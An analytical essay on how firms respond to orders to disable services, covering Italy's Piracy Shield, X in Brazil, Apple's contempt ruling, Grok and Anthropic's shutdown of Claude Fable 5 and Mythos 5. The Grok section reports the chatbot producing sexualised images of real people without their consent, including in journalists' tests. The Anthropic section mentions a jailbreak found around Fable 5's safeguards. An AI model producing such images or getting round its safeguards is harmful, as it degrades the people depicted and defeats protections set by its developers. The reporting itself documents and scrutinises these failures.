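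Much of this damage built up over time. Streamers abandon an IP address, the hosting company gives it to a new customer, and the customer inherits the block. Almost 99% of the IP addresses on the list were still blocked when the researchers checked, and the affected websites had been on blocked addresses for about 320 days on average. Since late 2024, website owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but the list is secret, so they may not know they are on a blocked address. The researchers think France has had few such complaints probably because it has blocked pirate streams for limited periods. Blocks that expired after the match would prevent much of the harm in Italy, even if rights owners chose their targets no more carefully.

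Despite this excess, the blocking was incomplete. Of 6,630 blocked website names that the researchers could track, 61% later pointed to at least one IP address that wasn't on the list. Some of those moves may have been routine, but others were probably attempts to get around the block. In a 2026 talk, *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright*, Sommese warned that politicians and football leagues elsewhere in Europe want similar rules.

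In these cases, Italian internet providers blocked only what the order listed, and the law gave them no way to object. A provider could therefore score 100% for completeness and zero for over-removal on the day that 40,000 websites became inaccessible. The over-removal rate measures what a firm disables beyond its orders, not the total damage, which also depends on how carefully the authority writes those orders.

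In October 2024 Italy extended the duty to block to companies that run DNS resolvers, the services that turn a website's name into its IP address. Cloudflare, which runs a popular one, has resisted. By mid-2025 Google was the only such company that Sommese and colleagues knew to be complying. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million, with one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voting against, according to everyeye.it's *"Non è vero che non sbaglia": la commissaria AGCOM smonta Piracy Shield*. An administrative court upheld the fine on 17 July 2026. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare said it would appeal and accused AGCOM of using disproportionate fines to punish legitimate objections.

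The measured damage supports Cloudflare's complaint about Piracy Shield, though the company has a commercial interest in avoiding filtering its resolver. In France, it complies more narrowly by blocking pirate sports sites that use its delivery network without filtering its resolver, and a Paris court accepted this and refused the broadcaster Canal+'s request for penalties, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026).

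### Whether specific orders lead to less over-removal

Granting a private complaint is usually the cheapest response. Under a general duty, a cautious platform can set its filters to catch anything doubtful. Even so, a platform can delete thousands of lawful comments and still leave illegal videos up for months, as the audit of takedown delays found on YouTube.

If an order names a specific item that turns out to be lawful, the mistake is the authority's. The host over-removes only if it also takes down posts the order didn't name, and it has less reason to do that because nobody will fine it for leaving them up.

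No study has measured whether firms over-remove less under orders, because authorities count only the items they listed, not what else firms removed. The known cases suggest that many firms do as little as they can. The hosts that received German removal orders in October 2023 blocked the material only in the EU, and X hid the Sydney stabbing video only from users in Australia. But these firms disagreed with the authority or at least had rules that allowed the material. A host with no opinion might remove more than the order required.

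In the Indian test, Dara's notices identified individual comments, but two of the three news sites deleted others as well. A government order naming one comment would leave the same doubt about the comments around it, and might increase that doubt, because the host would now know that the authorities are reading the page. Specific orders probably still lead to less over-removal than private complaints, but mainly when the firm has a tool that can remove only the listed item.

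Indian authorities often demanded removals on broad and vague grounds before the government tightened its procedure, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised Framework for Takedown Notices to Online Intermediaries*. India has also changed the rules that Dara tested. Intepat's *Website Takedown in India* explains that a rights owner's email no longer obliges a company to act under them, but that since February 2026 companies have had only three hours to obey a court or government order. The first change should reduce over-removal in response to private complaints, but the shorter deadline leaves companies less time to work out what an order covers.

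### Prudence and protest

Disabling too much is prudent when a firm doesn't have time to separate what the order covers from everything else, and when delay would do more harm than the excess. A small host with an hour to remove a video of a killing might reasonably take down the whole page. A prudent host will restore the rest once somebody has had time to look, while one that never checks is saving money on the review.

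Firms can also shut down more than they must as a protest. This extends the order's harm to people who had no part in the dispute, and some of them will blame the government. In January 2025, TikTok used a blackout it could hardly have avoided to appeal to Trump in a message to its American users. According to an earlier post linked in RNiK's *Piracy Shield* (2026), Cloudflare threatened to leave Italy over its fine. Leaving would have hurt Italian customers who had nothing to do with pirated football.

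The best evidence that a firm disabled more than it was told to in protest is that it had a narrower option and knew how to use it. Cloudflare's arrangement in France suggests that it can block pirate sites on its own network without withdrawing from a country, although AGCOM wanted more than that. The same test applies to Anthropic's shutdown of two models for all users in June 2026. A public campaign is weaker evidence, because a firm that had no choice might also complain loudly. An offer to restore the service if the government gives way is also weaker evidence, because the firm may need a change in the order before it can lawfully restore anything.

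If an order sets only a minimum, the authority can do little about over-removal of either kind, because it would need a rule against disabling too much before it could fine a firm for it. Authorities could instead state what must stay available and set a deadline for the firm to restore anything it disabled by mistake. The firm would then have to justify disabling more than it was told to, whatever its motive.

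## Telling honest dispute from evasion

A company that openly refuses a court order can be easier to deal with than one that claims to have complied. In 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, announced that the platform would defy a Brazilian judge who had ordered it to suspend certain accounts, so Brazilian authorities knew about the defiance within hours. The same year, Apple told a Californian court that it had complied with an injunction about its App Store. The judge took more than 15 months and two rounds of hearings to conclude that Apple had set out to defeat her order.

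### Four questions about conduct

Four questions about a firm's conduct help outsiders judge whether it is acting in good faith, that is, trying to achieve the order's purpose.

1. Did it obey while it appealed? If obeying would do something that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a model, a firm acting in good faith would ask a court straight away to suspend the order.
2. Did it say openly what it had not done? A firm that reports a gap lets the authority decide whether to insist. Google did this in 2012, when it told regulators that it still had some of its Street View data.
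3. Did the change achieve the order's purpose? If it didn't, it matters whether the firm expected that. Italy's internet providers blocked every address on the Piracy Shield list, and many pirate sites simply moved to new ones. That was hardly the providers' fault.
4. Did its internal records match its public statements? This is the most revealing question but the hardest to answer, because firms rarely release such records unless a court makes them.

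Publicly criticising an order while obeying it, as Anthropic did in June 2026, isn't bad faith. Looking for the cheapest way to comply isn't bad faith either, since almost every firm does that.

A system may still be available after the deadline for several reasons. Suppose a regulator orders a dating app to switch off its face-search tool by Friday.

- In an *open refusal*, the company leaves the tool on and says so. Clearview AI's response to European regulators comes close to this.
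- In a *lawful delay*, the company asks a court to suspend the order and the court agrees before Friday, so the tool stays on.
- In *slow execution*, the company warns the regulator on Wednesday that the tool shares code with its safety checks, and switches it off the following Tuesday.
- In *formal compliance*, the company removes the button marked "face search" on Friday and adds one marked "find similar people".

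Slow execution is easy to confuse with stalling. A firm is probably being honest if it explains the problem before the deadline, names a new date and keeps to it, and is probably stalling if the date keeps slipping and each delay earns it money.

### X in Brazil

After the attack on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court secretly ordered several social networks, under threat of fines, to block accounts he linked to the attack. On 6 April 2024 X said that Moraes had ordered it to suspend several accounts. A few hours later Musk wrote that he would defy the ruling and suggested that users could get around a block with a VPN. Moraes then opened an investigation into Musk.

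In August Moraes threatened to arrest X's legal representative in Brazil, and on 17 August X announced that it was closing its office there. Brazilian law requires X to have a legal representative in the country. On 28 August the court posted a summons on X itself in which Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new one, but X let the deadline pass.

On 30 August Moraes ordered Brazil's internet providers to block X until it obeyed his earlier orders, appointed a representative and paid R$18.3 million (about $3.3 million) in fines. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X faced a fine of R$50,000 a day. The block began shortly after midnight, and a five-judge panel upheld it on 2 September.

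Moraes also froze the Brazilian finances of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. X had closed its Brazilian office, but Starlink still had customers and money in the country. Starlink, which was among the providers that had to block X, told the telecoms regulator on 1 September that it would not do so until the court released its money, but gave in two days later. Moraes lifted the freeze on 13 September, after the government took R$18.35 million from X and Starlink to cover X's fines.

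Making one company pay another's fines because they share an owner is a drastic step. The president of Brazil's lower house criticised the freeze, and the journalist Andréia Sadi reported that judges on the court privately thought it excessive.

X argued that the orders were unlawful censorship. Musk called Moraes "an unelected pseudo-judge" who was destroying free speech for political purposes, and X began publishing the sealed orders so that people could judge them. The argument had some merit, because suspending a whole account also stops its owner from posting lawful things in future, which removing a single video does not. The public also can't easily assess an order it can't read. The American journalist Glenn Greenwald questioned whether Moraes was in effect making new law without Brazil's Congress.

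However, X was operating in Brazil, and a panel of the country's highest court had upheld the block. Musk had said in 2023 that Twitter, as X was then called, "doesn't have a choice but to obey local governments."

X openly refused to obey Moraes's orders while it disputed them, so it failed the first test. X may have been right to refuse if the orders were unlawful, but that is a separate question from whether it complied.

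X eventually appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and settled about $5.2 million in fines. Moraes lifted the block on the platform on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it. The fines were small for a company of X's size, so it probably complied because it was losing its Brazilian users. Bluesky, a rival network, gained more than a million users in Brazil in the first two days of the block. As the deterrence account predicts, X obeyed orders it had called illegitimate once disobeying them hurt its business.

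In an earlier case, in April 2023, Brazil's justice ministry asked Twitter to remove 500 accounts and posts that encouraged violence in schools. Twitter did not act until the government issued a decree threatening fines and a ban.

### Whether X's return in September was deliberate

On 18 September, many Brazilians could use X again, although the block was still in force. X had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, the company whose shared addresses caused trouble for Italy's Piracy Shield. Internet providers could not easily block X at its new addresses without also cutting off other Cloudflare customers.

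X said it had changed network provider because the block had disrupted the equipment it used to serve the rest of Latin America, and that the return of service in Brazil was "inadvertent and temporary." Moraes fined X R$5 million for violating the suspension. By the next day Cloudflare had reportedly agreed to separate X's traffic from that of its other customers, which let internet providers block X again. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, later said the company had neither helped X evade the block nor helped the authorities restore it.

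X changed provider deliberately, but nobody has established that it did so to get back into Brazil. Its months of defiance make its explanation harder to believe, and its engineers could probably have foreseen the effect. On the other hand, a company set on evading the block could have kept changing addresses, and X seems to have stopped after one move. It also agreed to the court's terms within weeks.

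X could have prevented the problem by doing its own geoblocking in Brazil, as it had done for the Sydney stabbing video in Australia a few months earlier. Its service would then probably have stayed off in Brazil whichever network carried it. The evidence does not clearly establish either deliberate evasion or an innocent mistake. X probably wanted to restore its service elsewhere and did little to keep it off in Brazil.

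Moraes closed the investigation into Musk in March 2026 at the request of Brazil's prosecutor general, who found no evidence of malicious manipulation by X. The closure helps X's case a little, but the investigation was about alleged obstruction and "digital militias" more broadly, so it doesn't settle what happened in September.

### Apple's new commission

The clearest evidence of formal compliance comes from a lawsuit between two companies. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. The resulting injunction required Apple to stop enforcing a profitable rule, and the court later obtained the documents in which Apple planned its response. Unlike a government shutdown order, the injunction came from a private lawsuit and did not require Apple to switch off a service.

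Apple usually takes a commission of up to 30% when someone buys digital goods inside an iPhone app. Its rules used to forbid developers from directing customers to other ways to pay. In September 2021 a federal court in California ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that did this. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. Apple could therefore lawfully keep its rule until the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute on 16 January 2024, so the delay of more than two years is not evidence of bad faith.

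Apple introduced new rules the same day. It now allowed links, but charged a commission of 27% on whatever a customer bought within seven days of following one. The Ninth Circuit's later opinion, which Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints, describes the other conditions:

- a link could not sit inside a visible button;
- its wording had to follow one of five templates;
- it could appear only once in an app, and never on a page where the customer could buy the same thing through Apple;
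- it could not log the customer in automatically;
- a customer who tapped it first saw a warning, in large bold type, that Apple was not responsible for privacy or security on the web.

Apple set its 27% commission by subtracting three percentage points from its usual 30% to allow for the cost of processing payments. It knew that developers' real costs would be higher. If processing costs a developer 5%, the developer pays a total of $3.20 on a $10 purchase, compared with $3.00 under Apple's usual commission.

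| | Bought through Apple | Bought through a link, 27% commission | Bought through a link, no commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple receives | $3.00 | $2.70 | $0 |
| Payment processing | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Developer keeps | $7.00 | $6.80 | $9.50 |

The developer would lose 20 cents by using the link even if every customer completed the purchase. Some customers would also give up along the way, which Apple called "breakage." If payment processing were free, the developer would keep $7.30 per sale, and the link would stop being worthwhile once more than about 4% of buyers gave up:

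1 − 7.00 / 7.30 ≈ 4.1%.

With no commission, the developer could pay for processing and lose about 26% of buyers before it was worse off (1 − 7.00 / 9.50). Apple had itself calculated a tipping point of this kind. The trial court found no evidence that any developer had chosen to use the links and pay the 27%.

### What the documents showed

Epic complained in March 2024, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held six days of hearings that May. She came to suspect that Apple was not disclosing how it had really made its decision, and ordered it to hand over the relevant documents. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. The hearings resumed in February 2025.

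The documents showed that in 2023 Apple had considered two plans. One had no commission but strict limits on links, and the other had a 27% commission but few limits. Apple studied how each would affect its revenue, then combined the 27% commission with the strict limits. Employees discussed how to make the warning screen "scarier." They chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary," and used the developer's name instead of the app's to make the screen "even worse."

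Apple had also told the court that a report by the consulting firm Analysis Group supported its commission. But the report was dated January 2024, and Apple appeared to have picked its rate in July 2023.

On 30 April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt. She barred it from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app and from imposing most of its limits on links. She also referred the company and one of its executives for criminal investigation.

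The revenue studies alone are weak evidence of bad faith, because any sensible company would estimate what an injunction will cost. Much stronger evidence is that Apple expected its terms to make the links uneconomic and gave the court reasons that its own records contradicted. For example, Apple said it had restricted links to protect customers' privacy and security, but for other purposes it let developers use links that logged customers in automatically. One of Apple's witnesses could think of no reason for the plain "button" except to stifle competition.

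### Apple's defence and the appeals

Apple argues that the injunction did not mention commissions. Gonzalez Rogers had written in 2021 that Apple was entitled to charge for its intellectual property, and Apple disclosed the 27% rate in the notice it filed on the first day. If Epic thought the rate was too high, it could have asked the court to amend the injunction. On this view, punishing a company for breaching an order's "spirit" means punishing it for breaking an unwritten rule.

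Some American courts do read orders this strictly. After a judge blocked the US Interior Department's ban on deep-sea drilling, the department promptly issued a new ban that was much the same. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, decided that this was not contempt because the judge's order had not forbidden a new ban, and Apple relies on that decision.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It reasoned that to "prohibit" something can include severely hindering it, and that a high enough charge has the same effect as a ban. If courts could punish only the methods they had listed, a company could respond to each new order with an unlisted method. The judges also thought two of Apple's limits broke the injunction's literal wording, which required Apple to allow buttons and "other calls to action." Apple's buttons were invisible, and its five templates allowed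 nothing else.

However, the court found that Gonzalez Rogers went too far by banning every commission. According to *Epic v. Apple*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple may charge for linked purchases, but only to cover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for sending the customer through the link.

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to decide whether a firm can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction that doesn't mention what the firm did (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). The federal government's lawyers take no side in the dispute but share Apple's doubts about that standard (AppleInsider, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments*, 2026). Epic replied in November that Apple's approach would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). A coalition of 32 states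 and the District of Columbia supports Epic, as do Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

A win for Apple would mean that American courts can't punish some kinds of formal compliance, so judges would have to write their orders more carefully. It would not show that Apple acted in good faith. Part of the contempt finding might survive anyway, because of the two limits that violated the injunction's wording.

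Apple behaved differently after the second order, obeying it while it appealed. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May 2026 Apple had charged no commission on linked purchases for nearly a year, although it told the Supreme Court that this was costing it billions of dollars. The new order was clear about commissions, but it also came with the threat of a criminal investigation, so it's hard to say whether the clarity or the threat made Apple comply.

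### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI. People can use it on X or through its own website and app. In late December 2025 many X users began asking it to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. One analysis of a 24-hour period in early January estimated that it produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

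Governments responded in several ways.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Blocked Grok, until 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Suspended access to Grok, until 23 January |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January | Opened an investigation into X |
| Philippines | 16 January | Blocked Grok, until 21 January |
| European Commission | 26 January | Opened an investigation into X |
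| Amsterdam District Court | 26 March | Banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 11 June | Found that X and xAI had broken privacy law |

Most of these actions did not order xAI to disable anything. The three Asian governments cut off access themselves, and the investigations were not orders. The Canadian commissioner cannot fine a company or compel it to change its policies, according to The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026). The Dutch ban was binding, but a private organisation had asked for it.

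On 9 January Grok's account on X stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. Everyone could still make them with X's "Edit image" button and on Grok's website and app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on the platform to put them in revealing clothing. X also promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal," but did not name those places.

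Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its investigation open. Malaysia restored access after the announcement, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

Nine Reuters journalists in Britain and the United States then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. They told it that the people in the pictures had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carried their results:

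- Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 17 of those cases the journalists had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person.
- On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every such request. The improvement in Grok's results may be real, but with so few prompts it could easily be chance. The journalists found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the images in such large numbers.

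X's announcement was therefore broadly accurate about public posts, but the chatbot remained largely unchanged. xAI might still have been introducing its changes when the first tests began, on the day of the announcement, but that can't explain the results two weeks later. Technical difficulty doesn't explain them well either, since three competitors' systems had refused the same requests. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters's questions with "Legacy Media Lies," and nobody outside the company has seen its internal records, so it isn't possible to tell whether xAI was slow, careless or content to fix only the part that people could see.

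The same problem came up in the Dutch case. xAI told the court about the measures it had taken, including limits on who could make images. Offlimits, the Dutch centre on online sexual abuse that brought the case, responded with screenshots. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*, Offlimits could still use Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video on 9 March, the day the two sides met.

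The court banned images of people "partially or wholly stripped naked" without their explicit permission, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while it was in breach. Both companies had to confirm to Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

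Geoblocking the Netherlands would not be enough to obey this order, because the order protects people who live there wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok must therefore stop undressing people everywhere, since it doesn't check where they live. Each defendant faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), but the total is capped at €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach that cap after 100 days and then have little more to fear from the order.

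In June the Canadian commissioner acknowledged that xAI had introduced restrictions and had promised to look for harmful images without waiting for complaints. But xAI accepted only some of his recommendations, and he found that X was still breaking the law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. People were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok that month. This doesn't prove a breach of the Dutch order, which would depend on whether any victims lived in the Netherlands.

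Ofcom had a narrower power. It explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act did not let it investigate illegal images made with the standalone version of Grok, because the law mostly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search (Ofcom, 2026). It continued to investigate X and found that some accounts could see pornography there without proving their age. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom pointed it out, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By mid-October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law over illegal content.

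### Money, wording and who can check

A company that objects to an order on principle has good reason to do so publicly, because a secret protest persuades nobody. Musk used X's dispute with Moraes to win support. A company that mainly wants to protect its revenue does better if the authority believes it has obeyed, and Apple had billions of dollars at stake. Grok is harder to classify because xAI first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, so the company could present a money-making change as a safety measure. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but regulators should probably worry more about compliance in form only when an order threatens a firm's income.

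The wording of an order also affects how a firm can evade it. Moraes named particular accounts, so X could either block them or refuse. The injunction against Apple specified what developers could put in their apps but not what Apple could charge, and Apple used its charges to evade the order. The Dutch court described the result it wanted, which leaves fewer gaps to exploit. But no image filter works every time, so even a company that tried hard might occasionally break such an order, and a judge would have to decide how many failures to allow.

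Outsiders could check some of these firms' claims much more easily than others. Anyone in Brazil could see whether an account was still on X, and nine journalists could test Grok in a few days. Apple's new rules were public from the start, but outsiders needed a court order to learn that Apple had expected them to fail. A regulator that can test a product itself has less need of the firm's internal documents. In February 2026 Ofcom announced that its staff would test Grok on X using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

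## The order to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic obeyed the US government's order to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, and anyone with a Claude account could see it happen. One programmer's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, recorded when the replies stopped. Few disabling orders leave such exact evidence or apply to a company's newest flagship product.

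Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, which used it to defend their own systems. Both are *hosted models*, meaning users reach them over the internet while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run.

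Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting both models.

### Why a foreign student in Ohio counts as an export

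Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

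American export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in Ohio gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a *deemed export*. The rule applies to anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so it covered some of Anthropic's staff.

Geoblocking could not satisfy an order like this. Suppose Anthropic had blocked everyone outside the United States:

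| User | Did the letter require a licence? | Would the block stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | No | No |
| French student in Ohio | Yes | No |
| French student in Paris | Yes | Yes |
| American in Paris | Yes, on its wording | Yes |

Geoblocking would still leave a French student in Ohio with access, because it sorts users by location, not nationality. OpenAI could obey Italy's privacy regulator by geoblocking in 2023 because that order protected people in Italy, regardless of nationality.

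It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

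The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But distillation is slow and imperfect, much like reconstructing source code, which the rule allows.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal authority is plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already clearly cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

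Given these doubts, Anthropic could have read the letter narrowly, as restricting only transfers of the models themselves. It could then have kept its foreign employees away from the weights, left the service on for everyone else and said it had complied. That would have been only formal compliance, since officials had told the company a few hours earlier that they wanted the models taken down. Anthropic instead read the letter as covering all access by foreigners. It doesn't appear to have asked a court to suspend the order, although another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government over it on 23 June.

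### The 90-minute deadline

Many news reports say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to switch the models off. The figure comes from a phone call more than four hours before the letter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat."

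Other outlets relied on similar sources. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the 90-minute figure to a source familiar with Anthropic. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) cites a source close to Anthropic, who said the call was a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable* (Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, Washington Post) relies on two people familiar with the discussions, who may or may not have worked for Anthropic. No official has confirmed the figure on the record.

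If the company's account is right, the callers set a 90-minute deadline. But nobody has reported that they cited a legal power, and officials told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, that they were trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. The call was therefore a request backed by a threat, which Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) describes as federal licensing restrictions.

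The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm, and the letter arrived almost three hours later. It bound Anthropic from the moment of receipt, so any reply that Fable 5 gave a foreign user that evening was arguably a violation. There is no report that the government penalised the company for any such reply.

### Four hours and 38 minutes

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The best evidence of when access ended is the script's log in Willison (2026), a blog post with the same title. Two sites that archive companies' service notices give other times. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) covers Anthropic, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) covers Amazon.

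| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in two of Anthropic's own products |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 pm | The script gets its last answer |
| 9:59 pm | The script gets its first refusal |

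Fable 5 stayed available to Willison for four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Axios also reported that users lost access by about 10 pm. His log alone can't establish when the last user lost access, because Anthropic may have cut people off in groups. But it is much better evidence than the company's notice, which announced the suspension more than an hour before Willison lost access. Staff may have posted the notice when they started work on the shutdown. A regulator that relied on Anthropic's status page would have recorded a delay of about three and a half hours.

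Other companies' notices are poor evidence of timing because the model may have stopped answering before they were posted. Notion, which makes note-taking software, announced, probably at 11:04 pm, that it had disabled Fable 5 (Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). The web-hosting company Netlify reported at 4:25 the next morning that requests to the model were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026).

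Nobody has published what Anthropic's staff did between 5:21 and 9:59. Other work probably took longer than switching off the models. The first refusal the script received included a message that recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and linked to Anthropic's statement, so someone had prepared the change with some care. Anthropic also had to brief its cloud partners, and its executives were talking to the administration after they learned the restrictions were coming.

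Anthropic had been on notice since the 1 pm call and had a chance to prepare, so its speed is not a good measure of how fast it could act without warning. Anthropic took nine hours from the call to complete the shutdown, which was still less time than OpenAI took to block ChatGPT in Italy (up to a day and a half).

### Clouds, foreign staff and government users

Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 through its own products and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There is good evidence that access ended through all of them, though the evidence is more detailed for some than for others.

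- **Amazon.** Amazon's notice at 9:26 pm relayed Anthropic's request to revoke both models "for all users in all regions." The notice doesn't show when Amazon finished. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the model as available again on Amazon's AI service on 1 July, after the suspension.
- **Microsoft.** GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot, its coding assistant. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) adds that Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry, lost the model too, but gives no time.
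- **Google.** The evidence here is indirect. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised on 30 June to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry." It could not have re-enabled a route that had stayed open.

Any claims that users kept access through one of these routes after that night are unconfirmed. On the public evidence, completeness for customers was at or very near 100%. Anthropic could achieve this because it had never published the weights.

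Outsiders know much less about whether Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The order explicitly covered them, as Anthropic acknowledged in its statement, but the company announced only that it had disabled the models for customers and users and did not say what it had done internally. The best sign that foreign employees lost access is that Lutnick specifically restored it to them on 26 June. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that they lost it, though an outside audit of the kind in the AI Kill Switch Act could check. The order did not stop American employees from using the models, and whether they kept using them isn't public.

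Government users seem to have lost access too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that federal agencies were among the more than 100 organisations that later regained Mythos 5. It is unclear how many agencies had been using either model. The Trump administration had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models earlier in the year, during a dispute over military uses of AI. The order did not cover agencies whose users were all American citizens or permanent residents, so cutting off any such agency went further than the order required.

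### Whether Anthropic could have cut off fewer people

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic explained on 30 June that it had disabled both models for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." It left all its other models on.

The customers Anthropic cut off unnecessarily were Americans and permanent residents in the United States. The order did cover users in other countries, such as the British hospitals that had been using Fable 5, according to a member of Parliament quoted by Nolan. Over-removal is the share of users cut off whom the order did not cover. It cannot be calculated here because Anthropic has not published how many users were in each group.

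Anthropic had a few narrower options, but none was good on the first night. It could have quickly built a prompt asking each user to declare that they were an American citizen or permanent resident. But many foreign users would have falsely confirmed this, and Anthropic would have faced criminal penalties for relying on a declaration it had reason to distrust. Checking passports would have been more reliable, but a company can't do that for a mass-market service in an evening.

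Keeping Mythos 5 on for vetted American organisations looks more practical, because there were few of them and Anthropic knew who they were. But large American companies employ many foreigners. When Lutnick let some organisations regain access on 26 June, he also exempted their foreign employees, which suggests sorting staff by nationality was an obstacle even for them. Federal agencies were probably the easiest to keep connected.

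The case for a total shutdown was weaker by the second week. Anthropic could have begun readmitting customers who proved their nationality, starting with agencies and firms that already check it for defence work. It does not seem to have done so before the government relaxed the order. That may have been a reasonable business decision, since executives expected a settlement within days and checking passports would have been expensive and unpopular. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to assess whether they need controls on users' nationality, so a company that received the same order today would have less excuse for shutting out every customer.

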